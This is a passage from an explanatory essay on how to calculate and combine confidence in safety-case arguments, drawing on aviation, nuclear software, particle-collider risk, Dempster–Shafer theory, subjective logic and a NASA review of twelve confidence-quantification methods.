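| All needed, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61.2% |
| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8)/3 | 85% |
| Partitioned, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 86.5% |
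| Contained | The largest of the three | 90% |
| Diverse | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |

The cumulative row assumes that the second subclaim has an 89% chance of being true if the first is, and that the third has a 95% chance if the first two are.

The examples come from Bloomfield and Rushby, with one correction. They print the weighted average as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 and give the answer as 0.865, but that sum equals 0.86. The answer is 0.865 if the 30% weight goes to the subclaim at 85% and the 20% weight to the one at 80%, as in the table.

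The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to call its subclaims diverse. Treating the three subclaims in the seven-day example as diverse would raise confidence from 22% to 96%. This would be clearly wrong, because detecting an attack doesn't stop it if nobody switches the system off. But the mistake would be harder to see in a technical argument with a hundred steps, so reviewers should check the choice of rule at each step as carefully as they check the probabilities.

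### What happens when a sideclaim is false

Whichever rule the assessor uses for the subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim. In the example of the unreachable code, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough. With 90% confidence in that, overall confidence is 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5%.

They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95% confidence, so by this calculation adding the static analysis more than doubles the doubt, from 5% to 10.5%. A developer who relied on this result would remove the static analysis from the safety case.

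The problem is that multiplying by 90% treats the main claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false. If the two arguments turn out not to be independent, the developer loses the benefit of combining them, but the tests may still be good evidence. The full calculation includes both possibilities:

P(C) = P(C | W) × P(W) + P(C | not W) × P(not W).

If the testing argument still gives 95% confidence when independence fails, overall confidence is 0.995 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 99%. The static analysis then cuts the doubt from 5% to about 1%.

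That figure may be slightly too high, because whatever made the arguments dependent could also weaken the tests. For example, if the developer discovers that both arguments rely on the same faulty specification, 95% is too high for the tests alone. But confidence in the tests would have to fall to about 55% before the combined argument was no better than the developer's initial 95%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood likewise counted a claim as false if its assumptions failed. This is a reasonable precaution when the assessor wants a lower limit on confidence in one argument, but it is misleading when the question is whether a second argument helps, because it can make useful evidence look harmful.

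Multiplication is more accurate when the claim would have little support without the sideclaim. For instance, if the developer ran all its tests on an old version of the software, the results may provide almost no evidence about the new one. For each sideclaim, the assessor therefore also needs to estimate how likely the main claim would be if the sideclaim were false. If the assessor sets this probability to zero, the safety case should give a reason.

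### Why a more thorough argument can score lower

A developer can argue in one large step that a program does what its customers need, or in two smaller steps that the code meets a detailed list of requirements and that this list matches a more general one based on the customers' needs. DO-178C, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, requires both lists for the three most critical levels of software, but only the general one at the next level down. Bloomfield and Rushby use the single-step version as an example of a cheaper but weaker argument. They consider it weaker because people are intuitively less confident in one large step than in two smaller ones.

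The product rule can give the opposite result. If an assessor has 90% confidence in the large step and 94% in each of the smaller ones, the two-step argument scores 88%. Every extra claim that isn't certain lowers the score, so, as Barrett and colleagues note, a safety case can score lower simply because it is more thorough.

Sometimes the lower number is the better one. The assessor may have given the large step 90% without thinking about what could go wrong in the middle. If so, the doubts raised by the two-step argument apply to the large step as well, and the assessor should lower the 90% before comparing the two arguments. Similarly, writing down the sideclaim about delays in the seven-day example lowered the score from 22% to 17%, but a developer who had never thought of it would not have been any safer.

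In other cases the rule itself is wrong. Suppose the developer in the seven-day example also arranges for outside researchers to report new attacks, and they have a 50% chance of detecting an attack within a day. Treating "the researchers detect it" as one more necessary claim would cut the product from 22% to 11%, even though the developer now has two chances to notice the attack. Under the new method, the two means of detection are diverse. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.52 × 0.5, or 74%, and confidence in the whole chain rises to 34%.

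Before developing the new method, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested raising the calculated confidence by hand when an argument takes smaller and better-justified steps. The new method still allows such adjustments. Barrett and colleagues worry that they are subjective and hard for others to reproduce, and suggest limiting them or requiring a written justification. That would help, but an assessor who can adjust the result by hand can raise it to whatever level the developer needs.

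The new method still partly penalizes thoroughness. It multiplies confidence in the sideclaims, so a developer that writes down five sideclaims at 98% each loses almost 10% of its score, while one that overlooks them loses nothing. Residual doubts raise the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors either ignore them as negligible or give each one a probability of having no effect. Among the published cases that Diemert and Weber counted, the five that reported residual doubts had about 20 each. If assessors are 99% confident that each of 20 doubts is harmless, and the doubts are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one isn't.

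Bloomfield and Rushby still find the old rules useful as a warning, because the product and the sum of doubts change sharply when a subclaim is weak or there are many subclaims. An average can hide one subclaim at 50% among many at 95%. Critics at NASA found implausible results in many such calculations. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the logic. In the abstract of a March 2026 revision, they recommend the method as an additional tool, for example to weigh the cost of more evidence against the confidence it would bring.

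If the probabilities are sound and the assessor has allowed for dependence, the chance that every premise is true is a lower limit on confidence in the conclusion. An assessor who puts the two-step argument at 88% can therefore be 90% confident in the program, even after considering every doubt the argument raises. But the assessor should be able to explain the extra two points by saying how the program could still meet its customers' needs if one of the steps were wrong.

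## Allowing for the chance that the argument itself is wrong

An assessor can give every premise a sensible probability, combine the probabilities correctly and still be badly wrong if the argument contains a mistake that nobody has noticed. This possibility hardly matters when the conclusion is far from certain. The made-up figures for the seven-day claim imply a 78% chance that the developer misses at least one deadline, and a 1% chance that the analysis is worthless would change that by less than one percentage point. The same 1% matters a great deal when an argument concludes that a disaster is almost impossible.

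Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", the report gives P(X | A), but its readers want to know P(X):

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

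Suppose a reader finds the argument very solid and puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. The reader also puts the chance of a catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000 even if the argument is flawed. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

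Even if the report's estimate were one in a trillion, or zero, the total probability of catastrophe would still be about one in a million.

If a mistake affected the report's estimate of one in a billion, it probably made the estimate too low, because nearly any other value would be higher. With an estimate of 40%, a mistake could just as easily have made it too high.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

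Ord and colleagues use published error rates to find a realistic value for P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower limit.

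Simple arithmetic also goes wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff have every reason to get drug doses right, yet studies imply that about 1–2% of doses are wrong. Risk analysts probably have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that analysts are many orders of magnitude more reliable. They suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and copying errors.

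To estimate P(A) for a particular argument, they split it into three parts. T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model based on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model specifies which bodies matter and where they are, and the calculation gives the chance of a collision. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory of gravity can be adequate for an asteroid even though it isn't exactly right.

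NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

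Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because of a flaw in its theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. He hadn't allowed for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A colleague could have caught the mistake in units by repeating the work, and another weapons designer might have asked about lithium-7, but a search for assumptions in Kelvin's day could not have identified radioactivity.

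### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues test their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, clumps of a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar collisions all the time, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived.

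A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because even in a universe where such disasters were common, any observers would be on planets that had happened to escape them. After correcting for this, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held.

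The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, changed several times. The legal scholar Eric Johnson traces its history in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC could do so under certain assumptions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

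In the resulting paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that the black holes should evaporate, then gave further arguments in case that was wrong. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they should also keep their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If this was wrong too, black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

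Ord and colleagues praise this structure but think the paper should not have been the final word. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a chance of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They could find no plausible numbers that met the limit without much further argument.

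CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 without destroying the Earth. This doesn't settle the dispute, because that outcome was almost certain whether the risk of disaster was one in a million or one in a billion.

### What to believe if the argument fails

The formula follows from the laws of probability, so the dispute is about the numbers that go into it. P(X | not A) is the hardest to estimate. Sandberg had seen this difficulty before the joint paper, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008). He agreed with Ord that most risk estimates assume the known physics that the experiment is meant to test, but added that it wasn't clear what the right kind of estimate would be.

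In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that if an argument turns out to be worthless, its readers should return to whatever they believed before they read it. Suppose a computer model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. Someone who knows nothing else about the election, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, should put the chance of victory at about 99.5%, because they would still put it at 50% if the model were broken. But a person's chance of winning a fair lottery with a billion players can stay at one in a billion, because a mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour that person than anyone else.

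An argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce a risk by a factor of 100 at most, however small the number it produces. The disagreement about the LHC is therefore largely about how dangerous it seemed before anyone wrote a safety report. If two readers both see a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, one who first put the risk at 1 in 1,000 ends up at about 1 in a million, and one who first put it at 1 in 100,000 ends up at about 1 in 100 million. The harmless record of earlier colliders is only a weak reason to start low, because the LHC was built to reach energies they couldn't.

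The chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is flawed must also refer to the same kind of flaw. Flaws are common but rarely dangerous if every rounding error counts, and rarer but more worrying if only errors that destroy the argument count. An assessor might combine a 10% chance of some error with a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, or a 0.1% chance of a fatal error with a 1 in 1,000 risk, and get one in a million either way. Combining the 10% chance with the 1 in 1,000 risk would give 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

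Johnson uses the error rates on their own, and suggests that a ceiling on the collider's risk has to allow for something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong. This is valid as a ceiling, and he says that a wrong assessment wouldn't make the machine dangerous. But it is so high that it gives a court little help in deciding anything. (His 1 in 10 also treats the 11% of flawed statistical results as a share of articles.)

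### Would this forbid everything?

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes his objection to an early version of the argument. A conference speaker had given at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the LHC safety papers were wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if they were. Yudkowsky did not object to the reasoning when it was stated in words, but he thought the speaker had made up the numbers and that they made shaky reasoning look authoritative. He also argued that no new physics paper could answer the objection, since that paper might be wrong too. He would rather debate the general rule of banning physics experiments whenever nobody can be absolutely certain they are safe.

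He is right that the numbers are guesses, but he has no satisfactory alternative. He admits that if he made a million statements as secure as "the Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world", he would be wrong more than about once. Yet he would be much more alarmed by a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider. He recognises this inconsistency but doesn't resolve it.

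His claim that no paper could help is too strong. If a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first argument's, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, that adds one in a billion to the total risk. Full independence is unlikely when the same community of physicists writes both papers. But even if a flaw in the first argument raised the chance of a flaw in the second to 10%, the added risk would still fall from one in a million with the first argument alone to one in ten million with both.

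Other critics said that the argument would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The collider is different because physicists had published theories in which it would make black holes. The reply works for the pencil, but it depends on judging which mechanisms are plausible, and people disagree about that for many new technologies.

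Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate for the original example is 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the report's figure, so even a reader who mostly disagrees with them should revise the estimate considerably.

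### A worst-case bound for engineers

Safety engineers have avoided guessing P(X | not A) by assuming the worst. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert whose only claim about a system is that, with probability 1 − x, its probability of failure on demand is below y. The expert's doubt is therefore x.

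The expert's statement leaves open how good the system is if the claim is true and how bad it is if the claim is false. In the worst case, a true claim is only just true, and the system fails with probability y. If the claim is false, the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues, with the probability of failure set to 1 if the claim is wrong.

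Engineers had been using a version of this reasoning informally. When assessors at Sizewell B relaxed the figure for the main protection system from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, they seemed at one stage to reason that, because they were fairly confident of the first figure, they could treat the second as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is justified.

The answer is demanding. Each row below gives the confidence an expert needs in a claim before treating 1 in 1,000 as a safe upper limit:

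| Claimed probability of failure | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.901% |
| Zero | 99.9% |

If the claim is made ten times stronger, the expert can have less than 0.1% doubt about it. Even if the claim is that the system is perfect, the expert can have only 0.1% doubt, because the final figure can never be smaller than the doubt. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even stronger claim. When Bloomfield and colleagues gave an earlier version of the bound in 2007, they thought it unlikely that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

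Bloomfield and colleagues also found that confidence in a claim can be surprisingly low even in a simple case. They gave 12 safety specialists a presentation about a safety-critical system, answered requests for more information and let the group discuss its judgements. Three specialists remained doubtful and gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its probability of failure was below 1 in 100. But when Bloomfield and colleagues averaged over the full range of these nine specialists' beliefs, the probability of failure was 1 in 100, exactly at that limit. The worst-case formula, which uses only the 90% confidence and the 1 in 100 limit, gives 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001, or about 11%.

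The gap between 1% and 11% comes from assuming that a system which misses its target never works at all. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and too conservative to be of much practical use until the system has built up a record of working without failure. If the expert is instead sure that the claim of 1 in 10,000 is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the confidence needed to support 1 in 1,000 falls from 99.91% to about 91%. But the factor of 100 is a new assumption that the developer has to defend.

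The bound applies only to the next demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against extending it to many demands by simple multiplication. Suppose the expert is 99.91% confident that the chance of failure per demand is at most 1 in 10,000, so the bound is 1 in 1,000. Treating this as a separate risk on each of 1,000 demands would give a 63% chance of at least one failure, but the true worst case is about 10%. The expert is unsure whether the system is good or bad, but that is already settled and doesn't change between demands, so the expert shouldn't count the doubt again for each one.

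### Backup claims

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, considers the risk to a passenger on the first flights of a newly certified type of airliner. In his example, 90% of such types have an accident risk of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind this one is faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. The figures are illustrative, but approved systems such as the Boeing 737 MAX do sometimes turn out to be much more dangerous than their safety arguments implied.

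Nearly all of the 1 in 1,000 risk comes from the 10% of bad types. If the manufacturer proved that the good types had a risk of 1 in a billion, the passenger's risk would barely change. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, conclude more generally that a stronger claim held with the same confidence doesn't reduce the worst-case risk in early operation. To reduce that risk, the developer has to lower either the chance that the claim is wrong or the damage if it is.

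Raising confidence in the main claim is hard. A backup claim instead limits the damage, by stating what the developer could still say if the main claim were false. For example, the main claim might be that a system fails no more than once in 10 million demands, and the backup that it fails no more than once in 10,000, for different reasons. If the assessor has 99.9% confidence in the main claim and no backup, the worst-case risk is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that the assessor also has 99.999% confidence in the backup:

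| | Chance | Worst probability of failure | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim true | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000001 |
| Main claim false, backup true | 0.099% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000001 |
| Both false | 0.001% | 1 | 0.00001 |

The total is about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The backup claim is a thousand times weaker than the main one, but adding it makes the worst case about a hundred times better.

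Confidence of 99.999% in the weaker backup claim comes mostly from confidence in the main claim, because the backup is true whenever the main claim is. The assessor only needs to be 99% sure that the backup would hold *if the main claim were false*. Experts should be asked for that conditional judgement, which is much more reasonable to ask for than a direct judgement of 99.999%, a figure that sounds too high to believe.

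The condition matters because whatever made the main claim false might also affect the backup, as when a proof and a series of tests depend on the same faulty specification. If that possibility reduced the 99% to 50%, the worst-case risk would be about 1 in 2,000, so the backup would only halve the risk. A good backup therefore rests on different premises, even if they support only a modest claim.

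Safety cases often contain material that the main argument doesn't need. Strigini observes that regulators are happy to see it, and he thinks they are right because it matters if the main claim is false. It would waste the developer's time only if the main claim were certain. At Sizewell B, the regulators accepted the weaker figure for the software partly because a simpler, hardware-based protection system stood behind it. Giddings and Mangano structured their paper on black holes in a similar way, so that each part matters only if the parts before it are wrong.

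A developer can add several backup claims, each weaker than the one before but held with more confidence. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that evidence for even modest safety can improve the bound during early operation. Backup claims matter most at that stage, because a long record without accidents eventually rules out very unsafe systems even without them.

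Certification usually treats an approved claim as true. In the slides for their 2024 paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that this is partly because it is simpler and partly because of commercial and political pressure, since no official wants to defend gambling with people's lives. People may also accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but be uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. CERN went further. According to Johnson, a senior official there told a reporter that staff had instructions to say the probability of a disaster was zero, not very small.

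The three researchers want companies and regulators to study how often approved safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. In aviation, one source is the airworthiness directives that regulators issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an aircraft already in service. Such a record would help assessors estimate how much to doubt a safety claim better than retraction rates in medical journals do, at least for new systems that resemble the old ones. An assessor of a completely new kind of system has no such history and has to use an error rate from another field, as Ord and colleagues did.

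## Alternatives to a single probability, and NASA's test of confidence calculations

Suppose two assessors each put the chance that a developer would shut its AI system down within a day at 50%. One has watched 100 realistic drills, of which 50 succeeded. The other knows nothing about the company. Critics object that a single probability doesn't show this difference, since 50% can mean either balanced evidence or no evidence.

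The two assessors' estimates change by different amounts when new evidence arrives. Suppose both began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next drill succeeds after r successes and s failures is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). One more successful drill raises the first assessor's estimate from 50% to 50.5%, and the second's from 50% to 67%.

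Ordinary probability can therefore express the difference, but only if assessors report the range of success rates they consider possible as well as a single figure. The single figure is enough if the developer must decide today whether to rely on a shutdown tomorrow, because both assessors should accept the same bet. The range matters if the developer could run ten more drills first, because the second assessor would probably learn much more from them than the first.

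### Belief and plausibility

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some of the probability uncommitted. For example, an assessor might assign 60% to "the company will shut down in time", 10% to "it won't", and leave 30% on "one or the other". Belief in the claim is the 60% that directly supports it. Plausibility is 100% minus the belief in its opposite, or 90%. An assessor with balanced evidence would put both close to 50%, while one with no evidence would put belief at 0% and plausibility at 100%.

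Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. The analyst multiplies every weight from one source by every weight from the other, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to 100%. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, rework a published example in which two kinds of evidence support the claim that a hazard has less than a one in a million chance of occurring:

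| | Claim true | Claim false | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Testing | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Combined | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |

The contradictory pairs have a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 19%, which leaves 81%. The pairs that support the claim have a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66%. Dividing 66% by the remaining 81% gives 81.5%.

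### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a famous counterexample to this rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and 1% sure that it is a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and 1% sure that it is a tumour. In the calculation in *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025), the doctors agree only on the tumour, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The rule discards the other 99.99% as contradictory and rescales the remaining 0.01% to 100%, so the combined judgement is that the patient certainly has a tumour.

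Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same answer. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, which acts as a veto, as it does in a logarithmic pool. If both doctors were right to rule those diagnoses out, a tumour would be the only possibility left. The mistake is to trust both doctors completely when they disagree about almost everything.

Suppose each doctor instead moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to "any of the three". Dempster's rule now gives 49% to meningitis, 49% to concussion and only 1.5% to a tumour. *Zadeh Example* also gets a realistic answer from the rule by setting the problem up differently. *DSmT*, which favours other rules, objects that an earlier defence of this kind solved a modified example and left Zadeh's own unsolved. The objection is fair, and it applies to the one-point change too. But an analyst can guard against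 results like Zadeh's by checking how much weight the rule discards. The rule discarded 19% in the hazard example. When it discards 99.99%, as in Zadeh's original example, the analyst should find out why the sources disagree before combining them.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, which is closely related, describes an opinion with three numbers that add up to 100%: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give formulas for calculating them from r successes and s failures:

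belief = r/(r + s + W), disbelief = s/(r + s + W), uncertainty = W/(r + s + W).

W is usually 2, and a larger value makes uncertainty fall more slowly. To get a single probability, the analyst adds to the belief a share of the uncertainty, usually half. For the shutdown drills this gives:

| Drills | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
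| 5 successes, 5 failures | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% |

The last column again uses Laplace's rule. The three numbers contain the same information as the counts, but with them the analyst can still see that information while working up through an argument.

The formulas also make uncertainty fall with every observation, however little the observations resemble real use. Herd and Heinemann apply the formulas to software that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. The software found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, which gives 95.6% belief, 4.3% disbelief and less than 0.1% uncertainty. They then sensibly add uncertainty by hand, because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data, but the formulas don't determine how much to add.

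### Updating an opinion while the system runs

Herd and Heinemann mainly aim to keep the opinion up to date once the car is on the road. A monitor checks each video frame and counts a violation if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, it uses the same formulas to turn the counts into an opinion. Eight good frames and two violations give 67% belief, 17% disbelief and 17% uncertainty.

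The monitor updates the main claim in two steps. It adds the new evidence to the old, then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest frames. Suppose the existing opinion is equivalent to 88 successes and 10 failures, giving a belief of 88%. Adding the ten frames lowers it to 87%. If the penalty then moves a sixth of the belief, matching the 17% disbelief from those frames, belief ends at 73%. Frames without violations carry no penalty, so belief then recovers slowly.

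This counts each violation twice. Herd and Heinemann do so deliberately, because they want a prompt warning more than an exact probability, so the result is not the chance that the claim is true. If every group of ten frames contained one violation, belief would fall from 88% to 47% after ten groups, on the same reading of the penalty, whereas simply adding the counts would give 89%.

The method has been shown to work only in simulation, where the monitor can look up the true position of every cone. On a real road, the monitor would need another way to know what the software had missed. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful because one hidden cone can affect many frames in a row.

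### Ranges and separate scales

A simpler option is to give a range of probabilities. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a system is safe between 10% and 90%, and the system then passes a test that a safe system is 19 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Updating each end gives a range of 68% to 99.4%. But if the assessor expresses complete ignorance with a range of 0% to 100%, the range never changes, because no amount of evidence can move a probability of 0% or 100%.

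Ranges also widen as arguments get longer. If an argument has ten independent premises, each between 95% and 99% likely, the chance that all are true is between 60% and 90%. A developer who needs 80% can see that whether the argument reaches it depends on where in the range the premises fall. Using only the midpoint of 97% for each premise would give 74%, with no sign that the argument could still reach 80%.

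The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and rates how well founded a finding is, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihoods can be used in calculations. For example, two independent premises that are each "likely" might have only a 44% chance of both being true. But there is no similar arithmetic for combining a premise held with high confidence and one held with low confidence.

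*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for combining such judgements without numbers. Assessors call a claim true or false only if they have strong knowledge about it, and otherwise call it uncertain. Strong knowledge means consistent evidence with an uncontroversial interpretation, from a trusted source that used a sound method. If a step's sideclaim is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, whether the subclaims are true, false or uncertain.

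In an example from Hafver and colleagues, software finds cracks in photographs about as well as experts do from the same photographs. Experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the software matches a physical inspection is uncertain. This verdict is reasonable, but the method gives the same result for one small doubt as for twenty large ones. Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version that treats "uncertain" as 50%. With 90% for the subclaims and 80% for the sideclaim, it gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 82%. They warn against using it because the number would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. They haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

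Some researchers prefer to count how many doubts, or "defeaters", a developer has answered, and report a score such as "three out of four defeaters eliminated". Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, points out that this score can be high even when the claim is improbable, if nobody has identified the important defeaters. In this example, a developer who eliminated the same three defeaters but never thought of the fourth would score three out of three.

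### NASA's review of twelve methods

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, investigated whether calculated confidence is a good enough basis for putting a safety-critical system into service. They found twelve methods for calculating it, described in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they looked for evidence that it worked and tried to find a case where it produced an implausible result.

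Only two of the methods came with empirical evidence. For one, the developers asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of short arguments. The method's formula differed from a student's judgement by roughly one step on a five-point scale, about as much as students differed from themselves when they repeated a judgement. This is encouraging, but the developers had fitted the formula's parameters to the same data, and agreement with the students doesn't show that their judgements were right.

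*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method that starts with questions about each item of evidence and lets assessors leave belief uncommitted when they don't know the answer. Part of the evidence for the method comes from a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation of it. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and eight were neutral.

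Graydon and Holloway imagine two hopelessly incompetent engineers, one of whom compiles a list of hazards while the other checks it independently. One of the method's questions is whether there is information on the competency of the personnel. The answer is yes, even though all the information shows that they are incompetent, so the list can score very highly. The method also takes a lot of work, because each item of evidence needs at least 51 elements of supporting argument. A safety case with 110 items, the average in Diemert and Weber's sample, would need more than 5,600 elements.

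Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable, so those three didn't pass the test either.

### One weak claim among many strong ones

One counterexample is for a Dempster–Shafer method that averages over hazards. A system has 21 hazards, and the evidence gives about 80% support to the claim that each is under control. Overall support is 80.1%. If the evidence for one hazard changes to 5% support for that claim and 90% against it, overall support falls only to 76.5%. The method's informal test compares support with uncertainty. Uncertainty is still below 10%, so the system passes even though one hazard is almost certainly out of control.

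Even when there are only a few claims, overall confidence can stay high after confidence in one of them collapses. In an example of another method, which uses a modified version of Dempster's rule, an engine has four safety requirements. When confidence in one requirement drops from very high to very low, the belief assigned to "very high confidence" in the engine's safety falls only from 98.8% to 97.3%.

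The averaging method's result also depends on how people count hazards. If the developer describes 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one, the system doesn't change, but support drops from 76.5% to (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815)/3, or 55.5%. Graydon and Holloway report 7.9%, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3, and conclude that the system would now fail. With the correct figures, uncertainty is only 7.5%, so the system might still pass. The way hazards are counted still affects the result, but less than they reported.

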